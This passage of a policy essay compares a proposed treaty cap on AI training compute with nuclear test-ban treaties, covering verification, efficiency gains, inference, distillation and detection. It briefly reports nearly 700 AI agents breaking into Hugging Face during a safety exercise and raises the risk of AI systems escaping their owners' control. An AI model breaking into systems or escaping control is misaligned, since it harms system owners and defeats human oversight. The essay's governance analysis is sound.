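Baker compares the problem with three groups of nuclear agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Baker finds no clear, prominent violation of the test bans; the most significant possible exception is the Vela event. The international monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests.

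This record is encouraging but limited. Few states are known to have attempted serious violations under the strongest systems, and Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about any that stayed secret. Baker also wrote in 2023, before the United States alleged that China had conducted a hidden nuclear test in 2020.

Checking a compute cap would resemble the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more than the monitoring of nuclear tests, because inspectors would be tracking equipment with many legitimate uses and searching for undeclared equipment. The IAEA's failure in Iraq is therefore the most useful one to study. The agency originally concentrated on nuclear material that governments had declared, and had very limited power to look for secret facilities. Iraq ran a weapons programme in buildings next to ones the agency inspected, and outsiders discovered how close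 it had come to success only after the 1991 Gulf War. Dozens of governments later gave inspectors broader rights.

Baker's conclusion, described as "qualified optimism", applies to training runs that use thousands of specialised chips and are verified through mechanisms on those chips. Baker expects the main objections to concern secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, and finds that nuclear agreements overcame comparable ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and states allowed cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less.

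The optimism depends on someone developing secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing private information. It also depends on governments setting up a limited verification system early, with powers they can easily expand. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA, for instance, began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's declared facilities.

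Baker makes a good case that each difficulty has a precedent. But the examples come from different treaties, so they do not show that one agreement could overcome all the difficulties together. As of 2026, the hardware methods are still under development, and the United States and China have not yet set up even a limited system for checking each other's training runs.

### Where governments stand

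The compute thresholds in existing laws trigger extra duties rather than cap training runs. A commenter on MIRI's post pointed out that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, which are 10 and 100 times MIRI's proposed limit. The commenter suspected that legislators chose these thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and MIRI agreed in its reply.

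The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not limits on training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where Beijing uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

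In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had launched their AI dialogue and that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither measure would limit the size of a training run.

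Even the incident channel needs further work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. One likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

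Some pressure for limits comes from within the industry. The September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent figures in technology and politics, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits based on perplexity. But the suggestion is not binding on competitors, and the US and Chinese governments still see AI as a source of advantage over each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

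Of the designs above, Daley's is closest to what the two governments have accepted, because it would require them to report large training runs but not to limit them. Reporting runs before anything has gone wrong is still a much bigger commitment than promising to call each other after an accident.

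## Why computing power is a weaker measure than explosive yield

The 1974 treaty limits yield, and most of the AI drafts limit training compute. The superpowers argued for years about how to estimate yield, but the explosive force of a kiloton stayed the same. By contrast, developers can train a more capable model each year with the same number of FLOP. They have also found ways to improve a model with little or no additional training compute.

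### What each quantity measures

The treaty limits yield, the energy an explosion releases. That energy destroys the target, and in a test, part of it travels through the ground to seismometers abroad whether or not the tester cooperates. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of no plausible way to hide an underground explosion above 10 kilotons. Even in the dispute over Soviet tests, American analysts had clear recordings and disagreed only about how to convert them into kilotons.

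Training compute is an input that outsiders cannot measure directly. A satellite can find a large data centre, and analysts can estimate its power use, but no signal leaves the building that shows how many operations went into a particular model. Outsiders therefore depend largely on the developer's records, which may be incomplete. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies may not disclose or even track the exact compute behind their models.

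A developer can also build up training compute in stages, by stopping a run, saving the model and continuing later. The finished model reflects all the operations together. In principle, the work can also take place at more than one site. By contrast, two 75-kiloton explosions do not amount to a test of a 150-kiloton device. A cap on compute therefore needs a rule about which operations belong to the same model. In War on the Rocks, Daley lists this among the questions governments would argue about, along with how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect.

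Even an honest developer might not know what to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that a large model can generate training data for a small one, and asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that trained the large one. Leaving it out would understate the compute needed to produce the small model, but including it would require inspectors to trace where every dataset came from.

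Most research spending on compute also falls outside the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 percent. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares of operations may differ. A cap on individual runs would still allow much of this work to continue, as long as each experiment stayed below the limit.

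### How fast a fixed cap erodes

How quickly a compute cap becomes less effective depends on how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Researchers have estimated this in several ways, and their results differ widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

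capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k shows how much a model improves when developers use more compute with the same methods, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

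e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is large because the estimate of k comes from only 12 models. The estimated improvement ranges from none to 50-fold, depending on the Llama generation used.

A study using data from 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 3 a year, but it covered only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements in post-training. For each level of capability, it identified the smallest training run that had reached that level so far and measured how quickly this record fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

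This method is simple, but a few unusual models can distort the result. For one level of capability, it gave a factor of about 30,000 a year. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a value between 2 and 200. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable but still predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

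In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10, with a likely range of 2 to 50. In a simpler comparison, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a widely used test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of two to five times a year.

The table applies four of these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column assumes, as in the previous section, that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

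| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | FLOP then needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time this takes on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 days |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 8 days |
| 10 times | 1,000 times as much | 10²¹ | 43 hours |
| 16 times | 4,096 times as much | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |

At 60 times a year, the cap would allow the equivalent of 216,000 times as much computing after three years, but so steep a trend is unlikely to last that long. If the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had loosened at even the slowest rate in the table, it would have allowed tests of about 4 megatons after three years, close to the yield of the largest US underground test.

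If training efficiency tripled each year, a run just under 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission under the MIRI draft, would after about four years match a 10²⁴ FLOP run from the start of the agreement. That would take about two and a half years if efficiency grew 6-fold each year, and less than two if it grew 16-fold.

In the formula, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and a model with 216 times the effective compute is not 216 times as capable. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale. Leading models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year. After three years of fixed compute, the gain would be about 0.9 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. On these central estimates, freezing the size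 of the largest runs would remove a little less than half of the yearly progress.

### Why a treaty could slow the erosion

These rates come from years when developers were free to build larger models and to publish or copy new methods. A treaty would change both conditions.

Some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the pattern continued up to 10²³ FLOP, all the improvements in the study would together save more than 20,000-fold. This is a bold extrapolation because none of the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. But if it is even roughly right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas in ever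 larger runs, and a cap on run size would stop that part of the progress.

Better data probably accounts for much of the rest. Developers now filter their data heavily and use existing models to write more of it. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than larger runs do. A compute cap alone would do little to prevent this kind of progress.

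A cap on large runs would, however, limit how good the models that write the data could become. MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 measures how quickly later developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, often with help from the larger model that reached it first. Under a treaty, small runs could keep learning from the models that existed when it began. The cap would therefore probably erode quickly until small runs caught up with those models, and more slowly afterwards, when there was no larger model to learn from. Even the first stage would matter to someone worried about job losses or cyberattacks with today's best models. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence, so the speed of the second stage matters more to it.

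Restrictions on research could slow both stages. If they reduced the yearly gain from 6 times to 2, the effective computing power allowed under the cap would grow 8-fold in three years instead of 216-fold. At 1.5 times a year, it would grow only about 3.4-fold. MIRI concedes that, even with its limits on research, it would be gambling that secret work would not make superintelligence possible with 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

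### Better models from smaller runs

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how capability can rise while training compute falls. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier.

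Computing power became a weaker measure of a model's performance mainly because post-training changed. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training might now need only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving varies by benchmark.

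Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. But large pre-training runs had also become less rewarding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

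Large runs may still matter, however. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model partly because competition left it too little time to apply the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5. It expected the next flagship model to use more compute than either. The compute used for post-training has also grown quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would close a hundredfold gap with pre-training in eight months. Post-training would then be too large to fit under a cap that counted all training.

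Inference is harder for a cap to deal with. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes heavy use of inference. These figures are illustrative, not experimental results. But if they are realistic, a model trained legally under the MIRI draft could match one trained with 100 times the permitted compute. None of the existing compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes any requirements on inference.

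Extra inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because performance levels off. Getting past each plateau takes substantial research, although developers are making quick progress. Extra inference also costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users.

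Cost would therefore discourage a company from serving millions of people this way, but it would be less of an obstacle to a government or criminal group that wanted a few valuable results. In research cited by MIRI, language models produced working cyberattack tools for about $24 each. The cost is also falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

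An AI model's capability depends partly on decisions its users make after training, such as how much computing power to use for inference. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of inference, so the negotiators of 1974 could treat a device's yield as fixed once it was built.

### What a small run inherits

Small runs can also build on earlier large ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer may be able to stay below a threshold entirely by reusing a finished model. Fine-tuning, the most direct way to do this, usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, 1 percent is about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than half the post-training limit in the MIRI draft. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a run, but the cap itself would not forbid it.

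With distillation, a developer does not even need the larger model's weights. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, a small language model that Google had trained, and required 3 percent of the compute. At the same ratio, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run could produce a model with most of the abilities of one that took 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio may not hold for much larger models, which do many more things, but companies evidently find the method worthwhile. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation.

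Inspectors could have trouble proving that a developer had used distillation. Testers found that GLM-5, a model from Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, but Denain and Wu note that AI-written text from the web in its training data could also be the cause.

Open weights make it easier to gain capabilities under a cap on training compute. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *Data Insights* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If a cap took effect today, developers everywhere could therefore start from models close to the current frontier. They could fine-tune them, train other models on their outputs or give them more computing power at inference, all without a training run near the limit.

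Test data is the nearest nuclear counterpart to an open-weight model. American designers certified warheads that entered service in the 1980s using measurements from before 1976, taken in tests of a size that the treaty later banned. But governments kept that data secret, and it helped mainly the countries that had carried out the tests. Another country that obtained it would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium and the factories to make a weapon. By contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can copy an open-weight model and use it the same day.

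### Where the comparison holds

The two cases are alike in one respect: when governments limit one route to a capability, people improve the others. After 1974, accurate missiles and extrapolation from smaller tests made high-yield tests less necessary. Halving a missile's miss distance cut the yield needed by a factor of eight, and the reasoning techniques behind GPT-5 cut the pre-training compute needed by roughly a factor of ten.

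Neither substitution began because of a treaty. American strategic researchers were already focused on accuracy before the 1974 summit, and OpenAI adopted the new post-training methods for commercial reasons. A limit would give developers another reason to pursue work they already found profitable.

AI developers also extrapolate, using scaling laws to estimate a much larger model's performance from several small ones. This helps them choose methods before they pay for an expensive run. But scaling laws are less useful for evading a cap than small tests were for designing warheads. The 1974 treaty limited the size of tests but not of weapons, so a government could deploy a large warhead without testing it at full yield if its designers could predict how it would perform. An AI developer who can predict how a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would perform still has to do that training run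 to get the model.

Small experiments would still prepare developers for when the cap ended or a government decided to break it. If efficiency had improved 6-fold a year for three years, a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP using the methods of three years earlier. The longer a cap lasted without limits on research, the more a violator would gain by breaking it. Weapon designers could also save up ideas for large tests, but a better design did not make a test hundreds of times more valuable.

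### Possible repairs

Lowering the cap could offset rising efficiency for a few years, but inspectors would have to watch more and more people during that time. To keep pace with a gain of 6 times a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²³ after one year, 2.8 × 10²² after two and 4.6 × 10²¹ after three. The last figure is below the level that MIRI chose to avoid catching hobbyists by accident. A commenter on MIRI's post imagined an extreme case in which 10²⁰ FLOP was enough for superintelligence. One H100 could perform that much computation in about three days, and the commenter thought a limit that low would be very hard to enforce.

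A fixed schedule could also be badly wrong, because nobody knows the true rate. Suppose the parties planned for a sixfold gain each year. If the real gain was threefold, the cap would be 8 times stricter than necessary after three years. If it was sixteenfold, the cap would be about 19 times too loose. It would be safer to test the best models trained at the limit each year and adjust the cap to the results. Pistillo and colleagues also want any threshold to include a procedure for updating it.

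Post-training could have its own limit, as in the MIRI draft. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests supplementing a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP with a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. This would catch reasoning models like GPT-5 more reliably than a single threshold. It would miss light fine-tuning, and inspectors would have to decide which models the lower threshold covered.

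*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring training and inference compute together, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. This should track capability better than training compute alone. But a developer cannot know during training how much inference someone will later use, particularly if the model's weights are public, so a treaty could not use this measure to determine in advance whether a run was legal.

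Limits on chips would address inference more directly, because a state needs chips to run models as well as to train them. They would also make it harder to split a forbidden run into smaller parts. But they would restrict ordinary uses of AI along with dangerous ones, which makes them more like limits on nuclear material than a test ban, and they would become harder to impose over time. *Data Insights* finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and that trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been smuggled into China through Malaysia.

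Governments could also use a training threshold only to pick out models for closer examination, as both *Beyond Training* and Pistillo and colleagues propose. If a harmless model crossed it, the developer would have to run some tests but could still use the model. The threshold could therefore be set lower than one that triggers a ban, which would leave more room for efficiency to improve. But a full evaluation comes after training, when a dangerous model would already exist. Inspectors could reduce that risk by testing copies saved during the run, though only if they could stop the run when a result alarmed them.

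## Differences in detection time, secrecy and bargaining

According to van der Vink and Paine, the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted rough estimates of Soviet yields because they expected one illegal test to achieve little and thought monitors would notice a sustained programme. Only part of this reasoning applies to a compute cap, because a single training run can produce a finished model.

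### One illegal test and one illegal run

An illegal test would have given Soviet designers measurements. To gain a military advantage from them, the Soviet Union would probably have needed more tests, and then it would have had to build and deploy the warheads. The whole process would have taken years, and each further test would have been another chance to get caught. If monitors have a 30 percent chance of exposing any one illegal test, they have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one in a series of ten.

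A developer who completes an illegal run already has the model. A model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each fills one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second can copy in about 13 minutes. Monitors who find the run only after someone has copied the model provide "information, not a warning", as Mark Daley writes in War on the Rocks. Serving millions of users would take many chips, but someone who wanted a few valuable results could start using the model the same day.

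Monitors therefore have to find the run while it is still going on. A hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. To have a 90 percent chance of finding it in that time, monitors would need about an 8 percent chance each day. If governments took two weeks to confirm the finding and intervene, monitors would need a daily chance of about 14 percent. With 10,000 chips, the run would last three days, and monitors would need a daily chance of about 55 percent even if governments could stop it at once.

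A formal model by two political scientists, Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, shows why speed matters so much. Leaving out a discount for delay, a state will keep an agreement not to arm if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is what the cheater gains from success, and k is the cost of trying.

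Suppose success is worth six times the saving and trying costs almost nothing. If a secret effort has a 1 percent chance of success in each period, the agreement holds as long as the other state has at least about a 5 percent chance of noticing. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the other state needs a 56 percent chance of noticing. Above about 17 percent, the agreement fails however good the monitoring is, because the cheater succeeds too often before the other state can react. Coe and Vaynman assume the chance of success in each period is small, since arming usually takes many periods. A training run that ends before the other government can respond does not fit that assumption.

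The best answer to this problem is to look for the preparations as well as the run. Anyone who wants a secret data centre has to obtain chips, a building and a power supply, which gives monitors more time to detect it than the run alone would. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar advantage in the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal cheating early enough for other navies to respond. The same governments failed to agree on limits for aircraft, partly because factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to military ones. Monitors would have a chance to find a hidden data centre while it was being prepared, as with the warships. But watching from outside would not help much if a declared data centre switched from inference to training, much as an aircraft factory could switch to military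 planes.

Not every breach would matter, though. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, doubling a run's training compute with the same methods adds about 0.12 points to capability, or two and a half months of recent progress at the frontier. A run at 100 times the cap adds about 0.77 points, or 17 months. The reasoning of the 1970s therefore still works for small excesses, which a treaty could tolerate as the 1974 treaty did, but not for large ones. It may not work even for small excesses if a dangerous ability appears suddenly at some unknown amount of compute, as MIRI fears.

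### Access that also exposes secrets

Catching a run inside a declared data centre requires access, and governments have often refused access for reasons that had nothing to do with cheating. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states fail to reach agreements, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own government in a war. An agreement must allow enough access to reassure one side without making the other too vulnerable, and sometimes no level of access does both.

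Iraq in the 1990s is their starkest example. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors had to visit his palaces and question the office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried about what inspectors would reveal. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a data centre to protect a military project might look equally guilty.

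The same problem affected the test-ban talks. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963 that concluded Moscow's main worry about inspections was that access to Soviet territory might give the United States more targets for a strike on Soviet forces. The paper's second explanation was that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their soil that they did not control.

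The Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided this problem by not covering underground tests. For years the Threshold Test Ban Treaty avoided most of it too, because a seismometer in Norway records ground motion and reveals almost nothing about missile bases or the design of the bomb. Test sites are also remote and have few other uses. Even when the two governments later allowed on-site measurements, they could limit these to the shock wave.

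Data centres are harder to isolate in this way. Daley draws on work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and how widely the economy and the armed forces use it. If the uses look alike, monitors have to inspect closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals a lot of other information. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise from a distance, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

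A large training cluster's buildings and power supply are conspicuous, but its chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. From the answers, the monitor could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its leading companies train their models.

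Training methods are especially sensitive under a compute cap, because improving them would be one of the few ways left to build better models. A rival who learned a developer's methods could build better models with the same permitted compute. Observers of peaceful nuclear explosions were not allowed to see the device, but MIRI's draft would have developers submit their training code to an inspectorate that includes both the United States and China.

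Governments have sometimes solved this kind of problem by narrowing what inspectors can see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually realised it could not accept them either. The 1987 treaty provided for more selective inspections. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* A banned missile, the SS-20, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons they gave off.

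A device that reported only whether a run had exceeded the cap would do the same for AI. However, the neutrons came from the missile itself, while a compute meter would depend on chips or records that the owner controls. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their method would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

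### Whether better monitoring narrows agreement

Daley goes further, arguing that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A state that fears what a rival might infer from its data will share less of it. The rival then has more doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's country use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the first state's fear of spying.

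AI could strengthen each part of this cycle. Software that detects a forbidden run could also work out a laboratory's schedule from a series of routine reports, especially if analysts combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. In a few years, AI systems may extract more from data that looks harmless today, so a cautious government would assume the worst when deciding what to disclose. Vaynman argues more generally in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that technologies such as small satellites and AI help states verify agreements, but do not make agreements easier to reach if they help equally with espionage.

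Daley is right that American demands for accuracy rose as seismology improved, but opposition to a complete test ban explains the rise better than spying does. Distant seismometers revealed very little, and by the late 1980s Moscow was willing to accept instruments on its own territory.

An episode from 1979 is also hard to blame on Soviet secrecy. Van der Vink and Paine report that American negotiators proposed a seismic station in Obninsk, Russia, and Moscow agreed a few months later. By then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. Coe and Vaynman believe that domestic quarrels over verification are bitter mainly because the inspections that would satisfy sceptics would expose too much. The dispute over seismology suggests that sceptics can be just as hard to satisfy when monitoring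 exposes very little.

Better monitoring has also made agreement easier. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union rejected inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too. The later SALT I agreement on strategic missiles succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then let each side watch the other without entering its territory.

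Daley's cycle is therefore most plausible where monitors need a state's cooperation to see inside a building. Better satellite images of data centres or better records of chip sales would probably help an AI agreement, as satellites helped SALT I. Better tools for analysing a data centre's internal records could hinder an agreement unless the owner could control what the tools revealed.

### Who has to agree, and what they give up

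Three governments negotiated the 1963 treaty and two negotiated the 1974 treaty. These governments ran the test sites and paid the weapon designers, so each could stop its own tests by giving an order. Private companies now lead AI development, as Fujimoto and Benz point out. Governments would sign a compute cap, but AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers would have to carry out much of it, and a company might violate the cap even if its government intended to comply.

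Lamberth and Scharre (2023) write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military AI, that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join. In the Cold War, two countries were often enough. The United States and China could likewise begin alone, but they would need help from other countries that host advanced chips and cloud services.

A treaty with more members would need a different kind of inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international organisation almost half the time, since it is impractical for a hundred states to all inspect one another. Such an organisation might struggle to hire AI experts, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a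 year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The stakes differ even more than the number of parties. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of little military value. The 150-kiloton limit fits this pattern because by 1974 the superpowers had large arsenals of tested weapons and cared more about improving accuracy than increasing yields.

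In AI, each side may believe that a temporary lead could become permanent. Daley concedes that the leader would then have no reason to accept even monitoring, though the country behind might welcome it. But if the most capable systems might escape their owner's control, winning the race would be dangerous for the winner too, and both sides would have a reason to stop. MIRI holds this view, but neither government has accepted a limit on that basis.

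The evidence of harm was also clearer for nuclear tests, because scientists could measure fallout in rain and in children's bones. The gravest danger people attribute to large training runs has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will. Incidents such as the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face have happened, but they come from running AI agents, so they are less direct evidence for limiting training. Writing in 2023, Baker expected states to be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority. Baker added that this could change as the risks became more pressing.

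A compute cap would also face much stronger demands for exceptions than nuclear test bans did. The superpowers took 18 months to agree on rules for peaceful nuclear explosions, and both eventually stopped conducting them. AI is mainly a civilian technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, and companies in medicine, transport and many other fields could argue that their own large runs deserved exceptions.

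Each exception would make the rule harder to enforce. Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Peacetime limits between two powers have survived with more complicated rules, but those rules did not have to accommodate a large civilian industry.

### Early runs and countries that stay out

Before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, American designers had 21 months to test at two to seven times that limit. The same notice before a compute cap would allow far larger excesses. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could complete about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 21 months, more than 2,000 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Even in 120 days, they could complete a run about 400 times the cap.

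The early tests also made small violations of the 1974 treaty seem less important. A rush of training runs could have a similar effect, because a model trained slightly over the cap would add little to the legal models everyone already had. The cap would then be easier to accept, but only because it would protect people from less. Governments that wanted to prevent a rush could pause large runs while they negotiated. Governments did this with nuclear tests in 1958, but the pause collapsed after three years.

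France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, but it still achieved most of what the public wanted, because fallout depended on how much each country tested. The superpowers also had far larger arsenals than France or China, so they could keep to the treaty without fear of falling behind.

A compute cap would likewise remain useful despite outsiders if the harm from AI grew steadily with the number of large models. It would not if one model could cause a catastrophe, or if an outsider published a powerful model's weights for anyone to copy. Members would also see an outsider overtake them while the cap held them back, and might leave the agreement to catch up.

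Countries behind the frontier might find a compute cap more attractive than France and China found the test ban. They could legally train models up to the limit, while the leaders could not train larger ones. Countries that are behind would be less enthusiastic if the leaders kept larger models they had trained before the cap, much as India objected to a test ban that set no deadline for the established nuclear powers to disarm.

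### Chips, buildings and warning

Supporters of a compute cap can reply that members would have a means of pressure that the parties to the 1963 treaty lacked. France and China could build and test bombs without the superpowers' help, but an outsider training a very large model would need advanced chips, almost all of which are made by a handful of companies. The governments of the countries where those companies are based could agree to cut off the supply. This would work best against a country with few chips of its own. China is developing its own chip industry, so it would be harder to pressure and would almost certainly have to be a member.

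The size of the largest data centres is another advantage. Daley argues that a frontier run can leave evidence before the model is finished because it needs so many chips and so much power and coordination. The argument is much weaker for a hidden site with 1,000 chips.

On secrecy, Baker replies that states accepted similar exposure in nuclear agreements, but this reply depends on inspection methods still under development. Baker also warns that weak monitoring can encourage cheating, because a state that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

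Two governments that could not agree on a limit might still agree to warn each other about large runs. Daley thinks this plausible if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from a sudden scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. Such an agreement would demand less than a cap, because a government that learned of a rival's run could respond with its own work instead of having to stop the run before it ended.

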